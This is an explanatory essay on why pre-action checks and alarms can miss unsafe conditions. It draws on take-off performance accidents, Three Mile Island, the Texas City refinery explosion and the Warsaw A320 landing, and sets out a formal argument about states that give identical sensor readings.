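# Whether pre-action checks and alarms observe every condition that matters for safety

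## What a pre-action check does and what coverage means

A pre-action check is a test run just before an action starts that can warn against the action or hold it back. An airliner runs one at the start of its take-off roll, a chemical plant may run one before a pump fills a vessel, and a software agent may run one before it executes a command. Such a check is one kind of monitor, which is any device, program or procedure that observes a system and can warn of an action or stop it. A monitor can work exactly as designed and still give no warning before an action that is bound to fail, because it does not observe the condition that will cause the failure. Safety engineers discuss this problem in terms of coverage, which is roughly how much of the danger a monitor can detect.

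### A warning for the flaps and none for the weight

Flaps are panels that extend from the rear edge of a wing and let it support the aircraft at a lower speed. A jet with its flaps in the wrong position may be unable to take off, so large airliners have a warning horn that sounds if the pilots push the throttles forward while the flaps are still in. The warning also covers some other settings, which aviation rules specify. On most airliners, it does not check the weight the crew used to calculate the take-off speeds.

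That weight matters because the pilot raises the nose at the rotation speed, which is higher for a heavier aircraft. Extended flaps and a correct weight are both success conditions, meaning facts about the system or its surroundings that must hold for the action to end safely. A monitor can err about these conditions by staying silent in an unsafe state, which is a miss, or by sounding an alarm in a safe state, which is a false alarm.

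On 9 July 2024, a LATAM Boeing 777 carrying 398 people took off from Milan Malpensa with its flaps set correctly but its speeds calculated from the wrong weight. According to *Final Report Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG* (2026), by Italy's air-accident investigation authority, ANSV, the training captain read the aircraft's gross weight off a cockpit screen, subtracted the taxi fuel in his head, and said the result aloud as 228.8 tonnes. The correct figure was 328.4 tonnes. Both pilots typed the wrong number into their tablets, and both tablets returned the same speeds.

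Investigators later compared the tablet's results for the two weights. The flap setting was 5° for both, so a flap warning would not have caught the error. The rotation speed was 149 knots for the wrong weight and 181 for the right one, and the wrong weight also produced a lower thrust setting. The pilot began to raise the nose at 150 knots, but the aircraft stayed on the ground. Its tail cut a 723-metre groove into the runway before the third pilot called for full thrust and the aircraft lifted off at about 178 knots. No one was injured. ANSV concluded that, until rotation, the pilot flying "had no warning or parametric reference" to alert him.

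Errors of this size have happened before. An Airbus A340 struck its tail at Melbourne in 2009, and a Boeing 777 freighter took off too slowly from Paris in 2015. In both cases, the take-off calculation used a weight 100 tonnes too low. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011) documents 31 accidents and incidents between 1989 and mid-2009 in which crews calculated or entered wrong weights or speeds. Some led only to a slow take-off. At Halifax in 2004, the crew of a Boeing 747 freighter used the weight from the previous flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank.

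### States that give the same reading

Let *s* be the state of the aircraft and its surroundings at the moment of the check, including the flap angle, the true weight, the figures in the computers, the wind, and everything else that affects the take-off. The monitor receives only a reading, *h*(*s*), where *h* represents the sensors and wiring that turn the state into signals. The designer chooses a rule *r* that turns each reading into an alarm or silence, so the monitor's output is *r*(*h*(*s*)).

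Suppose that *a* is a safe state, *b* is an unsafe one, and *h*(*a*) = *h*(*b*). Then *r*(*h*(*a*)) = *r*(*h*(*b*)), so the monitor does the same thing in both states. It therefore either raises a false alarm in *a* or misses the danger in *b*. This holds for any *r*, whether a simple switch or a neural network. A coverage gap is an unsafe state in which the monitor gives the same "all clear" as in a safe one.

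A different threshold does not help, since it is only another choice of *r*. Training a classifier on more data does not help either, because the classifier still has to work from *h*(*s*). Randomizing the alarm also does not help. A monitor that sounds on this reading with probability *p* gives a false alarm in *a* with probability *p* and a miss in *b* with probability 1 − *p*, and these probabilities always add up to 1. Memory can help only if past readings differ between the two states. If they do not, the same argument applies with *h*(*s*) as the whole history of readings.

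Statistics can still help a designer decide which errors to accept. If nearly every state that produces a given reading is unsafe, an alarm on that reading will usually be right, and the designer may reasonably accept the few false alarms. To tell *a* from *b*, however, the monitor needs another observation whose value differs between them.

At Malpensa, the observation missing from the check was already available on board. The crew had correctly entered the weight without fuel into the flight management computer, which handles navigation and performance, and the computer had added the fuel to get 328.9 tonnes. The tablets were not connected to it. Comparing the tablets' weight with the computer's would have shown a gap of 100 tonnes, where taxi fuel normally accounts for a few hundred kilograms. Instead, the crew compared the tablets with each other. Two tablets agree whether both pilots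 have typed the right weight or the same wrong one, so the agreement could not distinguish the safe state from the unsafe one. According to ANSV, the captain had turned two independent calculations into a "single point of failure" by saying the number aloud.

In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed requiring systems that would check the take-off figures for errors, check that the aircraft is in the right position on the right runway, and, on large transport aircraft, measure performance during the take-off run. The proposal covers new designs and, from around 2033, newly built aircraft of existing designs. It leaves out aircraft already in service, which ANSV regards as its main weakness.

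### Two ways to count coverage

Coverage is the share of unsafe states that a monitor detects in time to prevent harm. The Boeing 777 has a sensor for tail strikes, and at Malpensa its caution message came on eleven seconds after the tail had touched the runway. The message was correct and useful to a crew deciding whether to turn back, but it came too late to prevent the strike.

The word "share" is ambiguous because unsafe states can be counted in different ways. For example, suppose a simplified aircraft has two success conditions. The flaps are either set or retracted, and the weight entry is either right or wrong, which gives four states. A monitor that reads only the flaps behaves as follows.

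| Flaps | Weight entry | State | Flap-only monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | Right | Safe | Silent | Correct |
| Retracted | Right | Unsafe | Alarm | Detected |
| Set | Wrong | Unsafe | Silent | Miss |
| Retracted | Wrong | Unsafe | Alarm | Detected |

Three of the four states are unsafe and the monitor detects two of them, so its coverage by kind of state is 67%.

Now suppose that in a million take-offs the flaps are retracted 10 times and the weight is wrong 100 times. If the two errors are independent, both will occur together about once in a billion take-offs, which is rare enough to ignore. The monitor then catches 10 of the 110 unsafe take-offs, so its coverage weighted by frequency is about 9%. This figure and the earlier one are both correct for the same monitor.

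Coverage by kind depends on how finely the kinds are divided. If an analyst splits wrong weights into typing errors and arithmetic errors, the table grows to six states, five of them unsafe, and the same monitor now covers three of those five. The table is mainly useful for finding gaps, since the row marked "Miss" shows what the monitor fails to detect, however rare that state is. Working out how much risk the monitor removes also requires the frequency of each state and an estimate of how bad each outcome would be.

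Error frequencies are hard to obtain. The ten-to-one ratio is an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic. ATSB could count only reported occurrences, and it cites a French study that found errors in take-off figures to be frequent but generally caught by airlines and crews. The rate therefore depends on the stage at which errors are counted. For the take-off warning, the relevant errors are those that remain when the pilots push the throttles forward.

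Weighted coverage has another awkward property: it can change when nobody has touched the monitor. Suppose that better training halves the number of take-offs with retracted flaps, from 10 in a million to 5. The monitor now catches 5 unsafe take-offs out of 105, and its coverage falls below 5%, although flying has become slightly safer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied this effect in simulated self-driving cars. They define coverage as the probability that a monitor detects and mitigates a hazard, given that the hazard has arisen, which is a weighted measure. (Functional-safety standards also use the term diagnostic coverage, for the narrower matter of how well a component's built-in tests detect its own dangerous failures.)

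Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used a laser scanner and could apply the emergency brakes. They first let the network drive without the monitor, then replayed each crash with the monitor connected and allowed it to brake during the last two seconds. An alert before that window counted as a false alarm, and an alert followed by a crash anyway counted as a failure of the monitor. They found that further training of the network could make the monitor less effective, because the remaining hazards were increasingly of kinds the monitor could not handle. The network could even drive more safely by itself while the car as a whole became less safe. The simulated vehicle was primitive, so the result shows that the effect can occur but gives little indication of how large it would be on a real road. It still undermines the shortcut of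 measuring a monitor's coverage once and then multiplying its miss rate by each new controller's hazard rate, which the researchers call an illusory solution.

### What the software has to work from

Much of a modern monitor is software, which receives sensor readings and has no direct access to the flaps or the weight. In *Functional documents for computer systems*, Parnas and Madey (1995) distinguish quantities in the world from values in the computer, using four groups of variables. Monitored variables are quantities in the world that the system's users want it to measure, such as the flap angle. Input variables are the values in the computer's input registers, such as the number that arrives from the flap sensor. Output variables are the values in its output registers, such as the bit that switches the horn on. Controlled variables are quantities in the world that the system is supposed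 to affect, such as the sound in the cockpit.

Five relations connect the four groups. IN describes the sensors and says which inputs can occur for given monitored values. SOF describes the software, from inputs to outputs, and OUT describes the devices that turn outputs into effects. NAT records what nature and existing equipment allow, and REQ records what the system ought to do. With *m*, *i*, *o* and *c* for monitored, input, output and controlled values over time, the software is acceptable if, for every combination of them:

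IN(*m*, *i*) and SOF(*i*, *o*) and OUT(*o*, *c*) and NAT(*m*, *c*) together imply REQ(*m*, *c*).

In plain words, whenever the sensors, the output devices and the physical world behave as described, the software must bring about a permitted result.

The programmer controls only SOF, which takes *i* as its input, so IN plays the role that *h* played above. If REQ requires a horn for a wrong weight and silence for a right one, and no input register depends on the weight, then no program can meet the requirement. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, in *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for acceptable software to exist, so engineers can check whether it can exist before anyone writes code. The model also extends the earlier argument to imprecise sensors, where one flap angle can produce any of several neighbouring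 register values. If a safe state and an unsafe state can produce the same reading, even if they don't always, no program can respond correctly to both every time.

A proof that the software is acceptable can still leave a gap, because it depends on how accurately IN and NAT describe the world. When a sensor breaks, IN no longer holds, and the condition then permits any behaviour, including silence. Parnas and Madey acknowledge this and suggest separate, weaker specifications for broken devices. They also note that designers may assume that monitored values outside NAT will never occur.

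### Where a gap can open

A pre-action check can miss a condition at any of five points between the world and the decision to act. The most obvious is the list of conditions to check. If the requirements leave out weight, for example, the monitor will have no sensor or rule for it, and it will still pass every test against those requirements.

A condition can also be on the list while the sensor measures something else. Parnas and Madey remark that it is frequently impossible to monitor the variable of interest, so engineers have to measure a related one. This related variable is a proxy signal. For example, a monitor may read the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position, which leaves a gap whenever the position differs from the command.

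A monitor with the right signal may still be inactive. Most monitors have an arming condition, which must be true before they start working, and some have a latent failure, a fault that shows only when someone needs the monitor. The 777's flight computer normally replaces any take-off speed below its own calculated minimum. At Malpensa it could not calculate a minimum, so it accepted the take-off speed of 149 knots.

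A check can also become stale. It may be right when it is made but wrong by the time the action happens, if somebody moves a switch or loads more cargo in between.

The remaining element is the evidence path, which runs from the place where a safety-relevant fact appears, through the monitor, to the decision to allow or block the action. The flight computer at Malpensa could find no valid take-off speeds for the true weight at the thrust setting the crew had entered. It displayed the message "V-SPEEDS UNAVAILABLE" 25 minutes before the take-off run began, so the observation that distinguished the unsafe state from the safe one did reach the cockpit. The airline's flight manual forbids take-off with that message showing. The training captain read it out and said he did not understand it. The third pilot suggested checking a display switch, which was already in the correct position, and about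 half a minute after reading the message the captain told the others to proceed. None of the three knew what triggers the message, and the manual did not mention wrong entries as a possible cause. ANSV lists three earlier events on 777s, in 2013, 2015 and 2017, in which crews overlooked or misunderstood the same message.

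## Conditions the monitor was never built to check

A monitor's list of conditions usually comes from a written requirement. For the take-off warning, the requirement is paragraph 25.703 of both the US regulations for large aeroplanes and the European certification specifications, CS-25.

### What the take-off warning has to cover

The US rule took effect in March 1978 and the European one in January 1979. Both require a sound in the cockpit early in the take-off roll if the aircraft's configuration would not allow a safe take-off. EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors*, written by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to explain why it wanted to amend the rules, gives the European list:

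- wing flaps, or the similar devices on the wing's leading edge, outside the approved range for take-off
- spoilers or speed brakes (panels that rise from the wing to reduce lift or add drag) in an unsafe position
- parking brakes in an unsafe position
- pitch trim, which balances the aircraft nose-up or nose-down, in an unsafe position

The US list is the same but omits the parking brake. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed out the difference when it asked an advisory committee to help bring the two rules into line. The *Takeoff warning system* section of the Code of Federal Regulations still did not include the parking brake in December 2025. A warning that ignores the parking brake could therefore meet the US list and fail the European one, although a locked wheel is equally dangerous under both.

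The US list is not exhaustive, since it begins with the words "including any of the following". FAA's *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems* (1993) advises manufacturers to review each model for any other configuration or trim setting that could endanger a take-off. According to the reference article *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems (TOCWS)*, the warning on some aircraft types also sounds if the flap setting does not match the one in the flight management computer.

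The word "configuration" still limits the warning to how the crew has set the aircraft's movable parts. The 1978 rule's preamble, which the FAA quotes, describes the warning as a "back-up for the checklist", especially when something interrupts the checklist or delays the take-off. Its purpose is to catch settings the crew forgot. It was not designed to detect an error in the plan when the crew has set everything as planned.

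EASA lists many ways a plan can go wrong, including a wrong weight, a wrong runway length, too large a thrust reduction, wrong reference speeds, and a take-off from the wrong runway or from the wrong point on the correct runway. Even when a condition is on the warning's list, the warning may cover it only partly. The correct pitch trim depends on where the load sits, so a crew with a wrong load sheet may choose a setting that is normal for most flights but wrong for theirs. AAIB (2018) reported that a handling agent at Malta in September 2017 assumed passengers were spread evenly through the cabin of a Boeing 737, when more of them sat towards the front. The pilot had to pull much harder than usual to raise the nose.

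### A wrong temperature at Belfast

On 21 July 2017, a Boeing 737-800 registered C-FWGH took off from Belfast for Corfu with far too little thrust, which the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced to one number.

Airliners often take off with less than full thrust to reduce engine wear. On this aircraft, pilots request the reduction by typing an "assumed temperature", higher than the real one, into the flight management computer. Jet engines produce less thrust in hot air, so the computer sets the thrust that would be available on that hotter day. The computer also needs the real outside temperature, because a fan turning at a given speed produces more thrust in cold air. It uses both temperatures to calculate a target for N1, the speed of the engine's large front fan. N1 is expressed as a percentage of a reference speed and is the main indication of thrust in the cockpit.

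According to AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-86J, C-FWGH* (2018), both pilots correctly calculated the take-off on their tablets and compared the results. But one of them entered an outside temperature of −47°C while setting up the flight computer. The flight paperwork gave −47°C as the air temperature at a point high on the route, and the correct assumed temperature was +47°C. AAIB could not establish whether either figure caused the error.

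The aircraft left its stand and then returned because a nose tyre was worn. During the delay the air warmed by a degree, and the co-pilot recalculated the take-off. The commander updated the computer with the correct assumed temperature, 48°C, but replaced the wrong outside temperature with another wrong one, −52°C, which was the forecast for the top of the climb. The temperature at the airport was 16°C.

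The computer calculated a fan speed of 81.5% for air at −52°C, but the aircraft needed 92.7%. The engines therefore produced only 60% of their rated thrust. The crew noticed a problem at about 120 to 130 knots, with some 900 metres of runway left. The aircraft lifted off at the end of the runway, and a tyre hit a 36 cm tall light 29 metres beyond it. The aircraft climbed so slowly that it had reached only about 800 feet, 4 km away, when the crew applied full thrust.

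No one was injured and the aircraft was undamaged. The AAIB attributed this to the flat ground and lack of obstacles beyond the runway. The manufacturer calculated that the aircraft could not have climbed on one engine at that thrust setting.

### Why each check passed

The take-off warning had nothing to detect because the flaps were at a normal take-off setting, the AAIB found no fault with the aircraft, and the warning does not check the outside temperature.

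The comparison between the tablets passed because both held the correct temperature. The error arose later, when the commander typed data into a different computer. The airline's procedures required the other pilot to verify those entries, and the manual told crews to confirm that the temperature was reasonable. The AAIB could not determine whether the crew skipped this check or did it badly. The wrong temperature also disappeared from view as soon as a pilot moved to another page on the computer.

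The manual also required the crew to verify the fan speed but did not explain how. Each tablet had calculated the correct value, 92.7%, without displaying it. The printed flight paperwork gave a figure of 93.3%, which the pilots were required to use only if a tablet failed. As at Malpensa, the information that would have exposed the error was already on board, but no procedure used it in a comparison.

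During the take-off roll, the engine gauges looked normal. Each gauge has a marker at the target fan speed, and pilots mostly check that the needle has reached it. The flight computer set both the marker and the thrust from the same wrong temperature, so the needle reached the marker just as it would have on a correct take-off, but at a lower fan speed.

The only remaining check was the pilots' own sense of how fast the aircraft was gaining speed. The AAIB commissioned a human-factors report from Steve Jarvis, who concluded that a normal crew would be unlikely to notice the shortfall in acceleration. It was too small for the balance organs of the inner ear to detect, and human vision is much better at judging speed than changes in speed. Pilots also have no standard acceleration to compare with, because weight, weather and thrust vary from flight to flight. The co-pilot recalled that the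 arrow on his speed display, which grows longer with acceleration, had looked longer than usual. Jarvis suggested he was comparing it with the much shorter arrow pilots see in flight.

Some crews do notice that the aircraft is accelerating too slowly. AAIB (2020) describes an Airbus A321 at Glasgow in November 2019 whose crew had entered a wrong temperature for reduced thrust. They noticed the slow acceleration late in the take-off roll, and the commander applied full power just before V1, the speed up to which a crew can still choose to stop.

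### A check for this cause and a check for several

Boeing already had a remedy for the Belfast error. In December 2014 it warned crews about three earlier flights on which the computer had used a wrong outside temperature, and it later added an automatic check in version U12.0 of the computer's software. About a minute after the first engine starts, the software compares the temperature entered in the computer with the temperature measured by the aircraft's sensors. If they differ by more than six degrees, it deletes the entered temperature, the thrust reduction and the take-off speeds, and displays a message to the crew.

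At Belfast the difference was 68 degrees. The AAIB tested the software in a simulator and found that it would have deleted the entry. The pilots would then have been unable to engage the automatic throttle for take-off, because there would have been no target fan speed. The comparison works as both an alarm and a partial interlock (an interlock prevents an action while a condition is unmet).

C-FWGH had an older version, U10.8A. Boeing had offered U12.0 to airlines since February 2016, but the comparison also needed an update to the cockpit displays, which became available for aircraft in service only in January 2017. Boeing recommended completing both updates by January 2019 and estimated that they would take 6.8 hours of work per aircraft. Neither was compulsory. The AAIB asked the FAA to require both, and the FAA replied that it first needed to study the costs and compatibility.

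The comparison covers only the outside temperature. If the pilots enter that correctly but mistype the assumed temperature, the thrust will also be wrong and the software will find no disagreement. The AAIB therefore recommended a further check, in which the crew compare the fan speed calculated by the flight computer with an independent calculation, such as the tablet's. This would catch an error in the outside temperature, the assumed temperature or the selected thrust rating, because all three change the fan speed.

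The check covers more causes because it compares a later result, which several different errors can affect. It would still miss an error that both calculations share, such as the same wrong weight typed into both tablets, as happened at Malpensa.

### Measuring acceleration

An aircraft accelerates slowly if its thrust is too low for its weight, whatever caused the mismatch. Dragging brakes, slush on the runway and underinflated tyres also reduce acceleration. A monitor that measures acceleration can detect all of these problems, if they are large enough, without a separate sensor or rule for each.

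The equipment maker Honeywell developed such a monitor in 2012 and 2013 by changing the software of a terrain-warning device that many airliners already carry. The monitor compares the aircraft's acceleration with a minimum value, typically at a ground speed of 70 to 80 knots. At that speed the engines have settled at their take-off thrust and the aircraft can still stop easily. The monitor uses none of the crew's entries, so a typing error cannot affect its threshold.

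One threshold could suit aircraft of very different weights because of how airlines use reduced thrust. A light aircraft on a long runway takes off with a large reduction and a heavy one with a small reduction or none, so they accelerate at similar rates. Honeywell found this pattern in data from 73,669 departures by Boeing 737s and in similar sets for three larger types. Very few take-offs had an acceleration well below the common value. On short runways the normal acceleration was higher, so the threshold could be raised to match.

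The Belfast figures show why an early measurement is useful. At constant acceleration *a*, an aircraft reaches speed *v* after a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Radar data show that C-FWGH had travelled about 2,350 metres along its run when it reached rotation speed, which was 146 knots through the air and about 139 over the ground. Its average acceleration was therefore about 1.1 metres per second squared.

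The limit on thrust reductions gives an estimate of the planned acceleration. An assumed temperature may lower thrust by no more than 25%, so the crew had planned for at least 75% of rated thrust. They got 60%, which is at most four-fifths of the plan. Drag and friction take roughly the same force from both, so the acceleration fell by at least the same proportion, and the planned value was about 1.4 or higher. The available runway was 2,654 metres long.

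| | Planned thrust (1.4 m/s²) | Actual thrust (1.1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 75 knots | 28 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Runway left at 75 knots | 2,120 m | 1,980 m |
| Runway left at rotation speed | 830 m | 330 m |

Real acceleration changes during the roll, so these figures are approximate. At 75 knots the two take-offs differ by about 140 metres of runway, which a pilot at an unfamiliar airport could easily overlook. By rotation speed the difference has grown to 500 metres, which is obvious but too late to correct comfortably. An instrument that measures acceleration directly can detect the shortfall in acceleration, about a fifth, at 75 knots, before it has used up much runway.

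Stopping is also much easier at that point. If the brakes slow the aircraft at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 300 metres to stop from 75 knots, which leaves nearly 1,700 metres of runway. The AAIB tried the monitor in a simulator with the Belfast thrust setting. The alert sounded at about 75 knots, the pilots braked at once, and the aircraft stopped with 1,670 metres of runway left. If the real crew had tried to stop at V1, they would have used the entire runway even with an instant reaction and full reverse thrust. Under the more cautious assumptions of the certification rules, which include a two-second delay and no reverse thrust, the aircraft would have run off the end of the runway at about 80 knots.

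In the same trial, the monitor gave an alert for fan speeds up to about 84.5%, while the correct setting was 92.7%. Fan speeds between these values produce too little thrust for the planned take-off but do not trigger the alert. Some take-offs in that range would probably end without trouble as long as both engines kept running, but with less margin for an engine failure. A higher threshold would catch more of these take-offs but also produce more false alarms, each of which could make a crew abandon a sound take-off.

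Later work suggests that setting the threshold will take some care. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's updates, published as *AAIB Report Boeing 737-800, G-JZHL*, describe a study of four years of flight data from one airline. The regulator could not recommend a single acceleration value for all airlines to use when searching their recorded flights for slow take-offs, and it found that some statistical methods could hide such events. These findings count against copying a threshold from one fleet to another without testing it. They do not refute Honeywell's result, because the study covered only one airline and searching past flights is a different task from warning a crew.

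Aviation has been slow to adopt take-off performance monitoring. After a crash at Anchorage in 1970, US investigators asked for a way to judge acceleration during take-off, but airlines worried that it would lead pilots to abandon more take-offs at high speed. In 2015 a European working group concluded that it could not yet write a standard, partly because it lacked good data on runway conditions and aircraft performance. The AAIB replied that those obstacles applied mainly to more ambitious systems, which predict whether the aircraft can take off or stop in the distance left. Measuring acceleration alone avoids most of them. A new working group now expects to finish a standard for take-off performance alerts by the end of March 2027, in time for a planned European requirement, CS 25.704.

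### The wrong runway and the wrong weight

An acceleration monitor can detect the problem in one of two earlier accidents but not the other. On 27 August 2006, Comair flight 5191, a regional jet, was cleared to take off from runway 22, about 2,130 metres long, at Lexington, Kentucky. The crew lined up instead on runway 26, which was half that length. The aircraft ran off the end and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board.

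The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had failed to use the available cues to identify their location and had not checked that they were on the right runway. The unsafe condition was the length of runway ahead, while the aircraft was correctly configured and its engines were working normally. A take-off warning built to paragraph 25.703 is not designed to sound in these conditions. An acceleration monitor with a single threshold would not have sounded either, because the aircraft was accelerating as it should.

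A monitor that raised its threshold on short runways might catch some errors of this kind, as AAIB notes, but only if the thrust was too low for the runway in use. Checking the aircraft's position is the direct solution. EASA describes systems that use satellite navigation to determine whether the aircraft is on the intended runway and has enough distance left to lift off. Some versions of the terrain-warning device can already warn when an aircraft tries to take off from a short runway.

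On 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 departing Melbourne, entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into their performance computer instead of 362.9. They then used the thrust and speeds for the lighter weight. The tail hit the runway when the pilot tried to raise the nose. The captain applied full thrust, but the aircraft became airborne only after running past the end of the runway. It damaged equipment beyond the runway but returned safely, with no injuries.

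Here the wrong weight led to low thrust and therefore slow acceleration, which an acceleration monitor is meant to catch. The ATSB, which investigated, observed that crews learn to watch for the reference speeds, which gives them no way to detect slow acceleration. The wrong weight also made the rotation speed too low, and an acceleration monitor would not detect that error if it occurred alone. If a crew used full thrust with the speeds for a much lighter aircraft, the acceleration could be normal until the pilot raised the nose too early.

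Position errors are too common to treat as exceptions. The AAIB lists 33 accidents and incidents between 2004 and 2018 that involved take-off performance. In at least ten of them, the error concerned the choice of runway, its length or the point where the take-off began. An acceleration monitor might catch a few of these errors, but it would not catch them reliably.

### Checking causes or checking a shared outcome

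The Belfast case involves two kinds of monitor. A cause check tests one condition at a time, such as the flap position or the temperature entry. An outcome check measures something that many causes affect, such as acceleration. The fan-speed comparison falls between them because it combines several causes but happens before the aircraft moves.

The table applies the mechanisms above to six errors. "Taxi-out checks" means the temperature and fan speed comparisons together, and the take-off warning is one built to cover only the list in paragraph 25.703.

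| Error | Take-off warning | Taxi-out checks | Acceleration monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps retracted | Alarm | Silent | Silent |
| Outside temperature far too low | Silent | Both detect it | Alarm |
| Assumed temperature mistyped in the flight computer | Silent | Fan speeds differ | Alarm if the thrust is far too low |
| Same wrong weight in both tablets | Silent | Silent | Alarm if the thrust is far too low |
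| Brakes dragging | Silent | Silent | Alarm if the drag is large |
| Runway too short | Silent | Silent | Usually silent |

The top row shows that an outcome check cannot simply replace the older list. Retracted flaps produce less drag than extended ones, so an aircraft that cannot lift off at its planned speed may still accelerate well. A safe take-off depends on more than acceleration, and a check of acceleration alone will miss any error that leaves it unchanged.

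Cause checks can catch a mistake early. The temperature comparison runs soon after engine start, when correcting the mistake takes a minute or two, and its message identifies the wrong entry. Its limit can be tight, six degrees in this case, because the true temperature is easy to measure. But somebody has to think of each cause in advance. Boeing added the temperature comparison after earlier flights had revealed the problem, and a different typing error would need a different comparison.

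An outcome check can catch causes that nobody listed, provided they affect the quantity it measures. However, it acts later and gives less information. An acceleration alert does not show whether the brakes are dragging or the weight is wrong, so the crew's only sensible response is to stop. Its threshold must also allow for normal variation, so it will miss small errors.

This approach works only if the action has an early stage that reveals the result and that the operator can still reverse. A take-off has one, since the aircraft must reach 75 knots before it reaches 146. Filling a tank may have one too, if the level rises slowly enough at first for someone to stop the pump. A command that erases the only copy of a file has no such stage, so any check has to examine the conditions beforehand.

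## Signals that stand in for the state of interest

Even when a monitor is meant to check a condition, it often measures a proxy because the condition is hard to measure directly. The inside of a reactor is too hot and radioactive for many instruments, a landing aircraft cannot be weighed directly, and every extra sensor costs money and can break.

A proxy signal can fail to match the state it stands for in four ways. Something between the state and the signal may break, the state may move outside the sensor's range, the rule that interprets the signal may leave out a case, or the controller and its checks may depend on the same faulty sensor. Each of these failures has contributed to a well-documented accident.

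### A light wired to the command

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should, at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open. According to the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

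To close the valve, the control system has to send a signal that operates a mechanism, which moves the valve. The light depended only on the signal, so it would have revealed a failure to send one but not a jammed valve.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that the plant had installed this light in response to the same valve sticking open a year earlier. However, the light could not detect whether the valve was stuck open.

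A second proxy made the accident much worse. Operators judged how much water was in the cooling system from the level in the pressurizer. That normally works, because the pressurizer sits above the rest of the system and fills last. But if the pressurizer has a hole at its top, water can rise into it while the system as a whole is losing water. The operators saw a high level, feared they were overfilling the plant, and cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then without water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that the full supply would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

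Other signals contradicted the light. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, as it would be if coolant were escaping, but the operators were used to high temperatures there because of a slight leak. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and several instruments went off scale. The commission also blamed poor training and confusing procedures. This crew was probably not unusually careless. When the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply because the pressurizer level was rising. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

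### A level gauge far below the surface

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured at least 170. Operators had been restarting a distillation tower, about 170 feet tall, that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the operators should not have started the tower, because the level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning.

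The tower's level transmitter measured only a five-foot span, from about four to nine feet above the bottom, and the control room displayed the level as a percentage of that span. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, which summarizes BP's own investigation, the night shift filled the tower until the display read 100%. At that reading, the true level could have been anywhere from nine feet to ninety. The day shift began adding more liquid at 9:52 a.m., at 20,000 barrels a day, but heavy liquid did not start to leave the bottom of the tower until about 1 p.m.

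By then the liquid was about 158 feet deep, according to the CSB's final report, but the displayed level had been falling and was at 78%, or about 7.9 feet.

A stuck reading would have been less misleading than a falling one. The transmitter worked by buoyancy. A long weight, called a displacer, hung in the liquid, and the instrument measured how much of the weight the liquid supported. Let *h* be the liquid level above the bottom of the span, *L* the length of the span, *ρ* the density of the liquid and *ρ*₀ the density for which technicians had calibrated the instrument. In simplified form:

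reading = (*ρ*/*ρ*₀) × min(*h*, *L*)/*L*

The reading rises with the level while the liquid's surface is within the span. Once liquid covers the displacer, the last factor stays at 1, so the reading is *ρ*/*ρ*₀ and the instrument measures density instead of level. The operators were heating the tower, and hot liquid is less dense than cold, so the reading fell as the tower filled.

A reading of 78% has two possible explanations under this formula. The span may be 78% full of liquid at the calibrated density, or the displacer may be fully submerged, at any depth, in liquid that is 78% as dense. The operators assumed the first and kept feeding the tower. It overfilled, three emergency relief valves opened, and flammable liquid poured into a disposal system that released it from a stack near occupied trailers. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking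 the level by eye, was too dirty to use.

### A rule for being on the ground

Spoilers and reverse thrust help an airliner stop after landing, but either can cause a crash if it deploys in flight. An interlock therefore keeps them from deploying until the aircraft is on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the interlock relies on the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels.

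On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had been warned of sudden wind changes and, following their manual, flew the approach faster than usual. *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*, by the Aviation Safety Network, reports that the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers deployed only after the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes engaged about four seconds after that, because they required the wheels to be turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots and there was a layer of water on the runway.

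The rule for the spoilers required either enough weight to compress both main landing gear legs or both sets of wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The rule for the reversers required both legs to be compressed. The table shows a simplified version of this logic.

| Both legs compressed | Wheels above 72 knots | Spoilers | Reversers | Wheel brakes | When this can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
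| No | No | Locked | Locked | Locked | In flight, or a light touchdown on standing water |
| No | Yes | Available | Locked | Available | A light touchdown on a dry runway |
| Yes | No | Available | Available | Locked | A firm touchdown on standing water |
| Yes | Yes | Available | Available | Available | A normal landing |

Flight 2904 met the conditions in the top row for nine seconds and those in the third row for about four. The sensors worked and the logic followed its specification, but the specification treated an aircraft rolling on one landing gear leg, with its wheels slipping on water, as still flying.

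Part of this gap came from the rule, which required both legs to be down. Each leg had its own sensor, so the signals distinguished one leg down from none, but the rule treated the two cases the same. A rule that accepted one leg could have released the spoilers earlier, but it might also have released them if a gust briefly pushed one wheel onto the runway while the pilot still intended to climb away. The designers had to decide which error was worse.

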